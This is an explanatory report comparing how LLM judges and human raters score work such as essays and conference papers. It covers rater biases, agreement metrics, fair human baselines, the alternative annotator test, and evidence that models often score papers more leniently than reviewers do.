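# Score distributions and stated uncertainty in LLM judges and human raters

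## What is compared when a model and a person rate the same work?

Large language models (LLMs) now mark student essays, score research papers and grade the answers of other models. Researchers call a model an LLM judge when it is prompted to score or compare work in place of a human rater. LLM judges are used mainly because human ratings are slow and expensive to collect. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) cites an analysis of papers on text generation in which fewer than 8% of the studies that used an LLM judge explicitly validated it against human judgement.

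A model may score every paper two points higher than people do and still rank the papers in the same order. It may also match the average human score exactly while ranking the papers almost at random. A single figure for "agreement" can hide either failure, so anyone comparing a model with human raters has to decide whether to compare scores, rankings or both.

### The parts of an LLM judge

The model is only one component of a judge. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) proposes a checklist for reporting on judges that also covers the role the prompt assigns, the instructions, the criteria and their definitions, the input, the required output format and how the final score is computed.

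The prompt can be very short. One in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) describes the model as an expert evaluator, lists helpfulness, accuracy, clarity and completeness as things to consider, and requires a single integer from 0 to 100 with no explanation. It doesn't explain what separates a 60 from a 70. A rubric can provide that information, since it is a set of criteria, often with a written description of what earns each score. The template in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) has a slot for a description of each score from 1 to 5. Some researchers give the model the instructions that human raters received. In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) did this for every dataset in a collection of 20 whose original instructions were available, adding only a line telling the model to pick one of the permitted answers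 and not to explain it.

A language model produces text, so a program must turn that text into a number. Vaugrante and Hagendorff had their judges return the score as JSON, a structured text format, then extracted the number and converted it to a common scale from 1 to 7. A score of 50 on a 0–100 scale, for example, becomes a 4. Even after this conversion, changing only the scale moved a judge's average deviation from human raters by up to 0.93 points in their tests.

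Researchers also need rules for handling outputs that aren't valid ratings. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) used models to score essays written for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving examination, where each of five competencies earns 0, 40, 80, 120, 160 or 200 points. Some models answered 100, which isn't a valid score, and the program lowered it to 80. Bavaresco and colleagues replaced refusals and malformed answers with random draws from the valid annotations, which makes a model that often refuses look noisier than its actual scores are.

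A program can also extract more than one number from a model's rating. When the model writes a score, it assigns a probability to each possible score. If it puts 60% on a 6 and 40% on a 7, the program can record the more likely score, 6, or the probability-weighted average, 6.4. *JudgeMoE* (2026) treats this choice as part of the measurement and says that every report of a judge's results should state it, along with the score range and the extraction rule.

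### Rating and comparing

*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) defines two modes in which judges work. In direct assessment, also called pointwise scoring, the model assigns an absolute score to one response. In pairwise comparison, it selects the better of two responses to the same instruction.

Comparing pieces of work has advantages when only their order matters. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on grading legal answers, describes a study in which pairwise judgements recovered the order of the answers' levels almost perfectly, while rubric scores barely did. But the winner of a comparison may still be poor work, so a teacher can't decide who passes from a list of winners alone. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) notes that pointwise scoring matters most in applications that need calibrated absolute judgements, such as grading against a rubric or giving feedback to students. Peer review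 is another such application, since reviewers give each paper a number on a fixed scale. This report is about ratings and discusses comparisons only where they are relevant to ratings.

### The habits of human raters

Psychologists were describing the faults of human ratings a century before language models were used as raters. *Rating the Ratings* (Saal, Downey and Lahey, 1980) traces descriptions of the main faults to the 1920s and early 1930s. Many came from research on ratings of people in the army and in industry.

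Leniency and severity are tendencies to score consistently too high or too low. Eckes (2017), in *Rater effects*, reports that specialists generally regard this as the most pervasive and damaging rater effect. Saal and colleagues found that most studies measured it against the midpoint of the scale, which assumes that the average person under review deserves a middling score. That assumption fails if a firm hires well or a conference attracts mostly good papers, so a judge's leniency is only meaningful relative to other raters of the same work.

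Central tendency means that raters avoid the ends of the scale, so their scores cluster around its midpoint. Saal and colleagues distinguish it from restriction of range, in which scores cluster anywhere on the scale. A reviewer who gives every paper a 7 or an 8 out of 10 shows restriction of range but not central tendency. Papers on models usually use the term score compression, which means that a model's scores occupy a narrower part of the scale than human raters' scores.

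The halo effect, which Edward Thorndike described in 1920, occurs when a general impression influences ratings of separate qualities. A reviewer who admires a paper's idea may also give higher marks to its experiments and prose. Models show the effect too, but there is only weak evidence that they show it more than people do. When Sunkavalli compared models with two trained human raters on the same essays and traits, no model showed a stronger halo effect than the more affected of the two raters. Asking for each competency's rating in a separate call roughly halved the effect.

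Statistical models of ratings give severity a term of its own. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, applied one, the many-facet Rasch model, to human ratings of machine-written news summaries and separately to the ratings of 17 language models. For two neighbouring scores c and c + 1,

log [ P(c + 1) / P(c) ] = θ − ρ − δ − τ

where θ is the quality of the summary, ρ the severity of the rater, δ the difficulty of earning high marks on the criterion in question and τ the height of the step between the two scores. A rater whose ρ is one unit higher has odds of giving the higher score that are about 2.7 times smaller, and the factor is the same for every summary.

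### Why the human rating is not the truth

Severity is a nuisance that a statistician can estimate and subtract. Much of the remaining variation in human scores is opinion. Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence chaired the 2014 edition of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, split each review score, on a scale of ten points, into three parts:

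score = quality common to all reviewers + offset of this reviewer + this reviewer's own view of this paper

The variances were 1.28 for the paper's common quality, 0.24 for the reviewer's offset and 1.27 for the reviewer's individual view of the paper. Reviewers' habits in using the scale therefore mattered fairly little. With the offset removed, about half of the remaining variance comes from views that the paper's other reviewers do not share. Under this model, a single review typically lies about 1.2 points from the common quality (the square root of 0.24 + 1.27), and the average of three independent reviews still lies about 0.7 points away. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) found a split similar to that of NeurIPS 2014 at ICLR, another large machine learning conference. It fitted a related model to 134,912 reviews and attributed between 38% and 58% of the score variance to the paper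 itself, depending on the year.

More reviewers would shrink this noise, but even a very large panel would only show what reviewers have in common. Cortes and Lawrence give the example of two committees that both select papers by the number of references, so their decisions would be consistent but wrong. Saal and colleagues make the same point about ratings in general, since definitions of severity often appeal to a true level of performance that nobody observes.

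A model's score can be compared with a human reference, which is either one person's rating or the average of several. The result depends heavily on which people did the rating. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, used 1,600 summaries that three experts and five crowdworkers had all rated. One judge's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts and at 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers. Random error among the crowdworkers does not explain the gap, because their average was reliable and the experts predicted it no better than the judge did. A claim that a model "agrees with humans" therefore needs to specify which humans, and it needs a baseline for comparison because people also disagree with one another.

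### Four properties of agreement

Raters who score the same papers can be compared on how high their scores are overall, how widely their scores spread, how closely their scores match on each paper, and how they rank the papers. M is the model's score on a paper, H is the human reference for the same paper, and n is the number of papers.

- Mean bias is the average of M − H. A positive value means that the model is more generous than people.
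- The spread ratio is the standard deviation of the model's scores divided by that of the human scores. Below 1, the model compresses the scale.
- Mean absolute error is the average of |M − H|, the distance between the two scores with its sign removed.
- Rank correlation measures how far the two raters put the papers in the same order, whatever numbers they use. The usual version is Spearman's. With no ties it equals 1 − 6Σd² / n(n² − 1), where d is the difference between a paper's two ranks. It runs from −1 for reversed order to 1 for identical order.

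Mean bias averages signed deviations, so positive and negative ones can cancel, as Qin, Jie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Interpreting LLM Scores in Peer Review*. Mean absolute error avoids this by averaging absolute values. Their study treats level, paper-level distance and order separately throughout.

An invented example illustrates all four. Two models score five papers whose human averages range from 3 to 7 on a ten-point scale.

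| Paper | Human average | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 6.5 |
| 3 | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 6 | 3 | 7.5 |
| 5 | 7 | 5 | 8 |

Model A's scores differ from the human averages by +3, 0, +2, −3 and −2, and Model B's by +3, +2.5, +2, +1.5 and +1. The human averages have a standard deviation of 1.41. Model A's scores are the same five numbers in a different order, so their standard deviation is also 1.41. The standard deviation of Model B's scores is 0.71. The rank correlation uses the papers' ranks from lowest to highest score. The human ranks are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and Model A's are 4, 2, 5, 1, 3, so the squared differences are 9, 0, 4, 9 and 4, which sum to 26. Model B's ranks match the human ranks exactly.

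| Property | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean bias | 0 / 5 = 0 | 10 / 5 = +2 |
| Spread ratio | 1.41 / 1.41 = 1 | 0.71 / 1.41 = 0.5 |
| Mean absolute error | 10 / 5 = 2 | 10 / 5 = 2 |
| Rank correlation | 1 − (6 × 26) / 120 = −0.3 | 1 − 0 = 1 |

Model A's scores have the same average and spread as the human scores, but they order the papers slightly worse than chance would. Model B's scores average two points higher than the human scores and have half the spread, but they put the papers in the same order. The two models have the same mean absolute error. Which one is the better judge depends on how the scores are used. If a conference accepts the best two papers, Model B's scores would select papers 4 and 5, as the human scores do, while Model A's would select papers 3 and 1. If the conference instead accepts every paper that scores 6 or more, all five would be accepted under Model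 B's scores.

Model B's error is also easy to correct, because doubling its scores and subtracting 9 gives the human averages. Qin and colleagues use a similar transformation, which gives a model's scores the human mean and standard deviation without changing their ranking. It cannot improve Model A's scores, because their mean and standard deviation already match the human ones.

Real judges can differ widely in average score while correlating about equally with human scores. Across 977 ENEM essays, with total scores from 0 to 1,000, Sunkavalli found that Llama 3.3 70B averaged 30 points above the human reference and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 189 points below it. Their correlations with the human scores were 0.50 and 0.53, and all twelve models fell between 0.47 and 0.56. These are Pearson correlations, which use the scores themselves rather than their ranks, but adding a constant to every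 score doesn't change them either. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark for legal reasoning in German, reports several statistics side by side because a consistently strict judge can correlate highly with human raters while giving scores far from theirs.

### Calibrated scores

Calibration is a stricter standard. A model's scores are calibrated if, for every score s that it uses, the items it scores at s have an average human reference score of s. People may score some of the papers that a calibrated judge puts at 7 as a 6 and others as an 8, but the human average over all the papers it puts at 7 is 7.

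Calibration in this sense implies a mean bias of zero, because scores that are right on average at every level are right on average overall. The converse fails. Model A has no mean bias, but the one paper it scored at 6 has a human average of 3. (With a real judge nobody could test calibration on five papers, since each score needs many papers behind it.)

A calibrated judge can still be uninformative. Suppose a third model gives all five papers a 5. The human average for those papers is also 5, so the model's scores are calibrated. Its mean absolute error is 1.2, lower than that of either Model A or Model B. But its spread ratio is zero and its rank correlation is undefined, because every paper gets the same score, and a conference could not use those scores to choose among the papers.

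A human or model rater may state an interval as well as a score, such as "6, and with 90% probability between 4 and 8". Two raters who give a paper the same score can still state very different intervals. Before anyone can check an interval, they have to decide what it should contain.

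## How is a model's agreement with human raters measured fairly?

Researchers compare a model's correlation with human raters to a human–human baseline, which is the correlation of human raters with one another. This comparison often favors the model, because researchers correlate the model's scores with the average of several people's scores but correlate each person's scores with those of one other person. Averaging cancels some of each rater's idiosyncrasies, so an average is easier to predict than one person's score.

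*Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (Uehara, 2026) analyses an archive in which about 80 trained raters scored 140 recordings of spoken English, nearly all by second-language learners. On fluency, pairs of raters correlated at 0.39 on average, but a single rater correlated at 0.62 with the panel average. A model that correlated at 0.55 with the panel average would therefore do worse than a typical rater, though it would seem to do better if the baseline were 0.39.

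### The Spearman–Brown correction

The size of this effect follows from a simple model of ratings. Suppose that every rating is the sum of a value that all raters share and a deviation specific to one rater. Let V be the variance of the shared value across papers and E the variance of the deviations, and suppose that different raters' deviations are independent. Two raters' scores then vary together only through the shared value, so they correlate at

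r = V / (V + E)

The average of k raters contains the same shared value, but the variance of its deviation shrinks to E/k. If two separate panels of k raters scored the same papers, their averages would correlate at

R = V / (V + E/k) = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

The right-hand form comes from dividing V and E by V + E, which turns them into r and 1 − r. Statisticians call it the Spearman–Brown formula, and R is the reliability of the average. The same model yields two more correlations:

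- one person with the average of k others: √(rR)
- a perfect model, whose scores equal the shared value, with the average of k people: √R

For example, the variances that Cortes and Lawrence estimated for NeurIPS 2014 give V = 1.28 and E = 0.24 + 1.27 = 1.51, so two reviewers correlate at 1.28 / 2.79 = 0.459. For the average of three reviewers, R = (3 × 0.459) / (1 + 2 × 0.459) = 0.718. A fourth reviewer would correlate with that average at √(0.459 × 0.718) = 0.574.

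| Reviewers in the average | Reliability (R) | One other reviewer with the average | Perfect model with the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.64 | 0.95 |
| Very many | 1 | 0.68 | 1 |

A model that correlates at 0.57 with the average of three reviewers is therefore about as good as one more reviewer. Comparing 0.57 with 0.46 instead would make the model look clearly better than a reviewer. The formula also matches Uehara's measurement: with r = 0.393 and 80 raters, it predicts a correlation of 0.62 between one rater and the average.

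*Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) compares its LLM judge with human experts without this correction. The judge's correlation with the average of 16 experts was well above the paper's benchmark of 0.158, which is the mean correlation between pairs of experts. By the formulas above, one expert should correlate at about 0.34 with the average of the other 15, a much higher benchmark. The correction matters little when raters nearly agree. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), pairs of nine raters correlated at 0.967, so one rater should correlate at about 0.98 with the average of the other eight.

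The last two columns of the table show different standards. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) estimates both kinds of ceiling and describes them as the levels of a typical individual and an ideal model. Uehara's scorer, which combines speech-timing measures with a language model's rating, reached 0.82 against the panel average. That was higher than 81% of the individual raters but only 83% of what a perfect model could reach.

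The Spearman–Brown formula assumes that every item is equally noisy and has the same number of raters. *Rho-Perfect* (Cumlin, 2026) drops both assumptions by estimating the noise in each item's average rating separately and subtracting the mean of these estimates from the variance of the averages. In one set of film ratings, some films had 5 ratings and others had hundreds. When Cumlin split the raters into two halves, the halves' average ratings correlated at 0.73. A standard reliability coefficient predicted 0.90, and Cumlin's method predicted 0.72.

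### Holding out one rater

Researchers can also measure the human baseline directly. They remove one rater, average the other raters' scores, and correlate both the removed rater's scores and the model's scores with that average. They repeat this for every rater. Each round compares the person and the model with the same average, and the method requires no assumption about variances.

*Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) used this method with 36 participants. For 29 of them, a judge built on GPT-5 correlated better with the rest of the group than the participant did. The judge predicted the group's ratings about as well as the average of two randomly chosen participants. Averages of more participants did much better, but averaging several LLM judges helped only modestly, perhaps because models' errors are less independent than people's.

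Another fair method compares the model with individual raters instead of their average. *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026) correlated an audio-rating model's scores with those of each of three people, then compared the results with the correlations between those people. The two figures differed by at most 0.07 on five of eight qualities. On audio clarity, the model's correlation with people was 0.25, while the people's correlation with each other was 0.47. A model can exceed the human figure in such a test just by being less noisy than a person. In the NeurIPS example, a perfect model would correlate at 0.68 with a single reviewer, while two reviewers correlate at 0.46.

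### Agreement on the scores themselves

Even with a fair baseline, a correlation doesn't measure whether a model's scores are too high or too narrowly spread. Model B in the previous section had a rank correlation of 1 despite having both errors. Two families of coefficients penalise these errors.

Krippendorff's alpha compares the disagreement between raters with the disagreement expected by chance:

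α = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

For numerical scores, the observed disagreement is the average squared difference between scores of the same paper. The expected disagreement is the average squared difference between any two scores in the collection, regardless of paper. For Model B and the human averages, the observed disagreement is 4.5 and the expected disagreement is 5.0, so alpha is only 0.10. Alpha is 1 when the scores of each paper match and about 0 when scores are assigned at random. An ordinal version, common for rating scales, replaces squared differences with distances based on how many ratings lie between two scores.

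The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variance in individual scores that comes from differences between the papers. In an analysis of variance of the same ten scores, the variance is 1.25 from the papers, 1.94 from the offset between the raters and 0.31 from everything else. The "absolute agreement" version of the ICC counts the offset as error, and the "consistency" version ignores it.

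| Coefficient | Value for Model B | What lowers it |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation | 1.00 | Different order |
| ICC, consistency | 1.25 / 1.56 = 0.80 | Different order or spread |
| ICC, absolute agreement | 1.25 / 3.50 = 0.36 | Different order, spread or average |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.10 | Different order, spread or average |

The gap between ordinary correlation and ICC is usually smaller in real data. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports an ordinary correlation of 0.60 and an ICC of 0.51 between human and model ratings of how guarded 300 pieces of text were.

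Alpha can also be misleading when nearly every item gets the same score. The expected disagreement is then tiny, so a few mismatches can push alpha to zero or below. A low alpha in this case may be due more to the items than to the judge.

### How pooled labels flatter a judge

He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, tested how much the choice of baseline changes published conclusions. They reanalysed three studies from software engineering, taking the best judge that each had reported:

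- GPT-4-turbo on 1,163 summaries of Java and Python code, each with three human ratings for content adequacy, conciseness and fluency.
- GPT-4 on 400 commit messages, the notes that programmers attach to changes in code. Six people rated how well each message described the change and how well it gave the reason.
- Mistral Large on the readability of 124 pieces of Java code, which nine students had rated.

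They use the median of the human ratings as the pooled label and measure agreement with ordinal alpha. The table shows four of the nine comparisons.

| Task | Judge with the pooled label | People with one another | Held-out person with the others' pooled label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code summaries, adequacy (Java) | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Commit messages, description | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| Commit messages, reason | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
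| Code readability | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.40 |

The judge appears to agree with people more than they agree with one another on reasons and readability. Both leads disappear when the held-out person is also compared with pooled ratings. The judges' agreement was then lower than that person's in all nine comparisons, by 0.03 to 0.30, although the difference on readability was not statistically significant.

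A single figure for a whole benchmark also mixes clear cases with disputed ones. *Beyond correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) recommends separating items by how much people agree on them. A later study by He and colleagues did so and found that judges look best where people disagree most. For half of the commit messages, the six ratings of the reason spanned two points or more. On these, GPT-4 agreed with the pooled label at 0.63, while people agreed with one another at 0.40. A held-out person reached 0.57, and GPT-4's remaining lead of 0.06 was not significant.

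The judge's lead was more persistent on code summaries. Where all three people had given different scores for adequacy, GPT-4-turbo beat even the held-out person by 0.43. But those summaries were selected because the three people disagreed about them, so the people's agreement there was bound to be poor, while the judge's scores played no part in the selection. He et al. checked this explanation by putting a person in the judge's place and selecting summaries on which the other two raters disagreed. That person led by 0.48 in Java and 0.39 in Python, while GPT-4-turbo led by only 0.26 and 0.30 on the same summaries.

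Three newer models, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, did not consistently improve on the earlier results. On readability they scored between 0.17 and 0.19, lower than Mistral Large. Two systems that combine the ratings of several model agents matched the held-out person on readability, scoring 0.46 and 0.52, but fell well short on commit messages.

### The choice of human panel

Comparing a judge with a held-out rater is only as informative as the panel that supplies the other ratings. In Narayanan's study, experts and crowdworkers rated the same news summaries. Averaged over the four criteria, the largest judge, a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, correlated at 0.55 with the experts and 0.04 with the crowdworkers. A held-out expert correlated at 0.76 with the other experts, and a held-out crowdworker at 0.62 with the other crowdworkers.

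Correcting for noise can't reveal the problem. On coherence, Spearman–Brown gives a reliability of 0.79 for the experts' average and 0.83 for the crowdworkers'. Dividing the model's correlation with crowdworkers, 0.04, by √0.83 still gives 0.04. A larger model doesn't help either. From the smallest version of Qwen2.5 to the largest, which is 64 times bigger, the correlation with experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, while the correlation with crowdworkers never exceeded 0.05.

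Sixteen systems each summarised the same 100 articles, so Narayanan could measure how much of the variance in scores was due to the system and how much to the article. The ranges below cover the four criteria.

| Rater | Variance explained by system | Variance explained by article |
|---|---|---|
| Largest judge | 32–45% | 13–18% |
| Experts | 18–34% | 5–23% |
| Crowdworkers | 0.6–1.2% | 11–16% |
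| Expected by chance | 0.9% | 6.2% |

The crowdworkers' scores barely distinguish the systems, so they can't be used to rank summarisers, however consistent they are. The article being summarised explains somewhat more than chance would, but most of what the crowdworkers agreed on is due to neither the system nor the article, and Narayanan doesn't identify its source. Crowdworkers rated once, anonymously, while experts rated a second time after seeing one another's scores, and the experts' alpha rose from 0.41 to 0.71 between rounds. The experts' high agreement is therefore partly due to consultation, and a judge that falls short of 0.76 is not being compared with people who worked alone.

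### The alternative annotator test

Even with a good baseline, researchers must still decide how well a model has to perform before it can replace a human rater. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) proposed a statistical test for this in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*. The test needs at least three human annotators and, in most cases, 50 to 100 items.

1. Hold out one annotator. On each item, measure how far that person's score and the model's score lie from the remaining annotators' scores, using the root mean squared difference. If the others gave 4 and 5, a model's 5 is off by 0.71 and a held-out person's 3 by 1.58.
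2. Calculate the share of items on which the model is at least as close as the person, and the share on which the person is at least as close as the model. Ties count for both.
3. Subtract an allowance, ε, from the person's share, because a model's ratings are cheaper. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.1 for crowdworkers. A paired t-test then checks whether the model's share is significantly higher than the reduced figure.
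4. Repeat with every annotator held out in turn, and correct for the number of tests.
5. Count the annotators the model has beaten. It passes if they make up at least half of the panel.

The size of the allowance, ε, strongly affects whether a model passes. Suppose an expert is at least as close on 70% of items and the model on 60%. With ε at 0.2, the model has to beat only 50%, so it can win against someone who is usually the better rater. When Calderon and colleagues varied ε, almost every model passed on almost every dataset when ε was above 0.3, and almost none passed when it was below 0.05.

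Calderon and colleagues applied the test to six models and ten datasets. With plain instructions, at least one model passed on eight of the ten, but none passed on the experts' ratings of the news summaries that Narayanan used. Adding four rated examples to the prompt raised the average share of those experts that GPT-4o-mini beat from 0 to 77%, while its correlation with them rose only from 0.49 to 0.60. Calderon and colleagues attribute the change to the examples, which brought the models' score distributions closer to the human one.

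Passing the test justifies using the model in place of one more annotator from the same pool, for the same task and criterion, but it doesn't show that the model can tell good work from bad. The experts gave 89% of the summaries a 5 for factual consistency, and Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that a model that always answered 5 would pass because of ties. They propose giving rare scores more weight to prevent this. They also prove that the ideal judge under this test returns the panel's average for every item. Averages vary less than individual scores, so passing doesn't show that the model's scores are spread like a human's either.

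*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), which shares all three authors with the original test, compares panels of raters instead of individuals. It draws three human ratings per item, swaps one for the model's and compares Krippendorff's alpha (α) before and after, over many random resamples. Disagreement, defined as 1 − α, may grow by at most 10%. For example, if human alpha is 0.60, the mixed panel must stay above 0.56. The method also works when different people rated different items.

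Across 18 models and 20 datasets, 71 of 201 model-dataset combinations passed with a standard prompt, and 95 passed when each model used its best prompt. On one image dataset with known correct labels, the test passed 8 of the 9 combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people, and none of the 36 that were less accurate. But a model that answers at random can pass where human alpha is below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues advise against using the test below 0.2. The test doesn't detect errors that models share with people, at any level of agreement. A pooled panel can also hide differences between groups of raters. Three of four models that passed on the safety of chatbot conversations failed when the comparison used only Latinx annotators.

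## Do models score higher or lower than human reviewers?

Most language models give research papers higher scores than human reviewers do, often by one to three points on a ten-point scale. Adding a few sentences to the prompt can remove nearly all of this gap, and some recent models give lower scores than human reviewers.

The largest comparison comes from Qin and colleagues, who used 7,083 papers submitted to ICLR in 2024. Each paper had three to five human reviews, whose average score served as the human reference. DeepSeek-V3.2 rated every paper under ten prompts. Qin and colleagues then chose the prompt that produced the ranking closest to the human one and used it for three more models: GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

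### Ten prompts for the same papers

Five of the prompts form a series. The baseline tells the model that it is an ICLR reviewer and supplies the paper and a review form. The second and third add reviewing guidelines and rules of conduct. The fourth tells the model that it is an area chair, the senior reviewer who oversees a paper's other reviewers. It instructs the model to give scores of 6 and above only to papers with clear novelty, sound methods and strong evaluation, and to choose the lower score when undecided between two.

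The fifth prompt gives 5.0 to 5.5 as the typical average at large conferences and adds an instruction to form a preliminary rating and then lower it. The usual deduction is about one point, or up to two for papers with noticeable weaknesses. The remaining five prompts use a different review form and vary the reviewer's tone.

| Prompt | Mean bias | Mean absolute error | Rank correlation | Standard deviation of M − H |
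|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | +1.460 | 1.577 | 0.377 | 1.157 |
| With guidelines and conduct rules | +1.399 | 1.528 | 0.399 | 1.148 |
| Selective area chair | +0.199 | 0.942 | 0.387 | 1.153 |
| Marking-down rule | +0.052 | 0.961 | 0.321 | 1.183 |
| Standard tone | +1.330 | 1.464 | 0.423 | 1.127 |
| Constructive tone | +1.295 | 1.449 | 0.389 | 1.148 |
| Critical tone | +0.748 | 1.115 | 0.403 | 1.146 |

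The area chair prompt removed most of the bias but barely changed the ranking. The marking-down rule came closest to the human average and had the lowest rank correlation of all ten prompts. The close average is unsurprising because the prompt included a typical human average and told the model to subtract points. Subtracting the same amount from every paper would not have changed their order, so the lower correlation must come from deductions that varied between papers or from the prompt's other changes.

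The last column shows that the scatter left after subtracting the average bias is between 1.13 and 1.18 for all ten prompts. The instructions therefore shifted the scores as a group but barely reduced the errors on individual papers. Under the marking-down rule, DeepSeek scored 48% of papers too high and 44% too low, and the errors cancelled in the average. Someone with enough human ratings to estimate the bias could instead use the standard prompt and subtract 1.33 from every score. That would remove the average bias, with less scatter and a better ranking than the area chair prompt achieved.

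The prompt's tone affected some criteria more than others. The critical prompt told the model not to lower scores mechanically, but overall ratings still averaged 0.58 points lower than with the standard prompt. With the critical prompt, DeepSeek's soundness scores, on a four-point scale, were 0.08 points below human reviewers' scores, while its contribution scores stayed half a point above theirs. The rank correlation for soundness also fell, from 0.348 to 0.229.

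None of the ten prompts brought DeepSeek's scores nearly as close to the human ratings as the text of the papers allows. Qin and colleagues also trained SciBERT, a much smaller language model for scientific text, on the human ratings of four fifths of the papers and had it predict the rest. Repeating this for each fifth gave a rank correlation of 0.607 and a mean absolute error of 0.790. Unlike DeepSeek, which had only its instructions, SciBERT had learned from thousands of ICLR ratings.

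### Results from other models

In *When Your Reviewer is an LLM*, Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2025) found a similar sensitivity to instructions in GPT-5-mini. They gave the model one reference paper for each possible score, chosen because all its human reviewers had given it that score. Across 1,441 papers from ICLR 2023 and NeurIPS 2022, the model's scores averaged 6.86 and the human reviewers' scores averaged 5.70.

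Zhu and colleagues also tried two other prompts on the ICLR papers. One left out the reference papers, and the model gave 66% of submissions an 8. The average score was about 7.3, calculated from the shares they report. The other prompt told the model to act as the most critical reviewer on a committee and to assume that most submissions are mediocre or flawed. The average fell to about 5.8, close to the human level, but 73% of the papers received a 6.

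*AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues, 2026) found much larger gaps on 50 randomly chosen ICLR 2026 submissions. Human reviewers averaged 4.3, GPT-5 averaged 6.8, and Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-VL both averaged 7.9. GPT-5 still ranked the papers somewhat as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.60. The other two models had correlations near zero, and their average scores for accepted and rejected papers differed by less than 0.1 points, compared with 1.53 for human reviewers.

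The scale in the prompt may explain part of these gaps. Its wording seems to come from NeurIPS, which two of the prompt's questions mention. The scale defines a 5 as "borderline accept" and includes an instruction to use both 4 and 5 sparingly. The human average was 4.3, so a model that followed this instruction would tend to avoid the scores nearest that average. The scale can't explain everything, because the written reviews were generous too. Phrases such as "highly recommend" or "significant contribution" appeared in 47 of Llama's 50 reviews and in 44 of 192 human ones.

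*LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) had 12 models rate 898 papers from NeurIPS 2022, ICLR 2023 and ICLR 2025. Most models gave higher scores than the human reviewers, but GPT-5.4 gave lower scores on both ICLR samples, and GPT-5.4-mini gave lower scores on all three samples. Every model received the same prompt, apart from each conference's rating scale, so the difference in direction comes from the models.

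| Papers | Model | Mean bias |
|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2023 and NeurIPS 2022 | GPT-5-mini, with reference papers | +1.16 |
| ICLR 2024 | DeepSeek-V3.2, standard prompt | +1.33 |
| ICLR 2025 | Llama 3.3 70B | +1.81 |
| ICLR 2025 | GPT-5.4 | −0.54 |
| ICLR 2026 | GPT-5 | +2.5 |
| ICLR 2026 | Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-VL | +3.6 |

Models score higher than human reviewers in some rows and lower in others. The rows don't support a ranking of the models, because the studies differ in their prompts, scales and mix of strong and weak papers.

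### Are models too kind to weak papers?

Zhu and colleagues concluded that GPT-5-mini overrates weak papers and agrees more closely with human reviewers on strong ones. Papers with a human average of 3.5 received 2.48 points more from the model, while papers averaging 7.5 received 0.34 points less. The four models that Qin and colleagues tested showed a similar pattern. They scored papers in the lowest human group 2.40 to 3.22 points too high and those in the middle group 1.19 to 1.73 points too high. In the highest group, some models scored papers too high and others too low.

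Part of this pattern would appear even with a perfect judge, because papers are grouped by their human average, H, which is noisy and also enters the bias, M − H. Papers with very low averages include many whose reviewers happened to be harsh, and those with very high averages include many whose reviewers happened to be lenient.

The NeurIPS 2014 figures from the previous section indicate the size of the effect. The average of three reviews has a reliability of 0.72, so a paper whose average is two points below the conference mean has an expected quality only 0.72 × 2 = 1.44 points below it. A model that scored papers at their true quality would seem to overrate such a paper by 0.56 points on average, and would seem to underrate a paper two points above the mean by the same amount.

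The gaps in the lowest group are too large for noise alone to explain. They also reflect the model's tendency to score higher overall and to use a narrower range of the scale. The figures can't separate these causes, so Qin and colleagues use the groups only to describe their sample. A cleaner test would sort papers by one reviewer's score and compare the model with the average of the others, so that the same errors don't affect both the grouping and the comparison.

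Grouping papers by the conference's decision reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, since decisions depend partly on the same reviews. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) uses this grouping to compare models from three companies. Google's Gemini gave higher scores than human reviewers did to rejected papers, papers accepted as posters and papers chosen for talks. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic did not differ significantly from human reviewers on rejected papers or posters, but gave lower scores to papers chosen for talks. Those papers tend to have had enthusiastic reviewers, so any other judge would be likely to score them somewhat lower.

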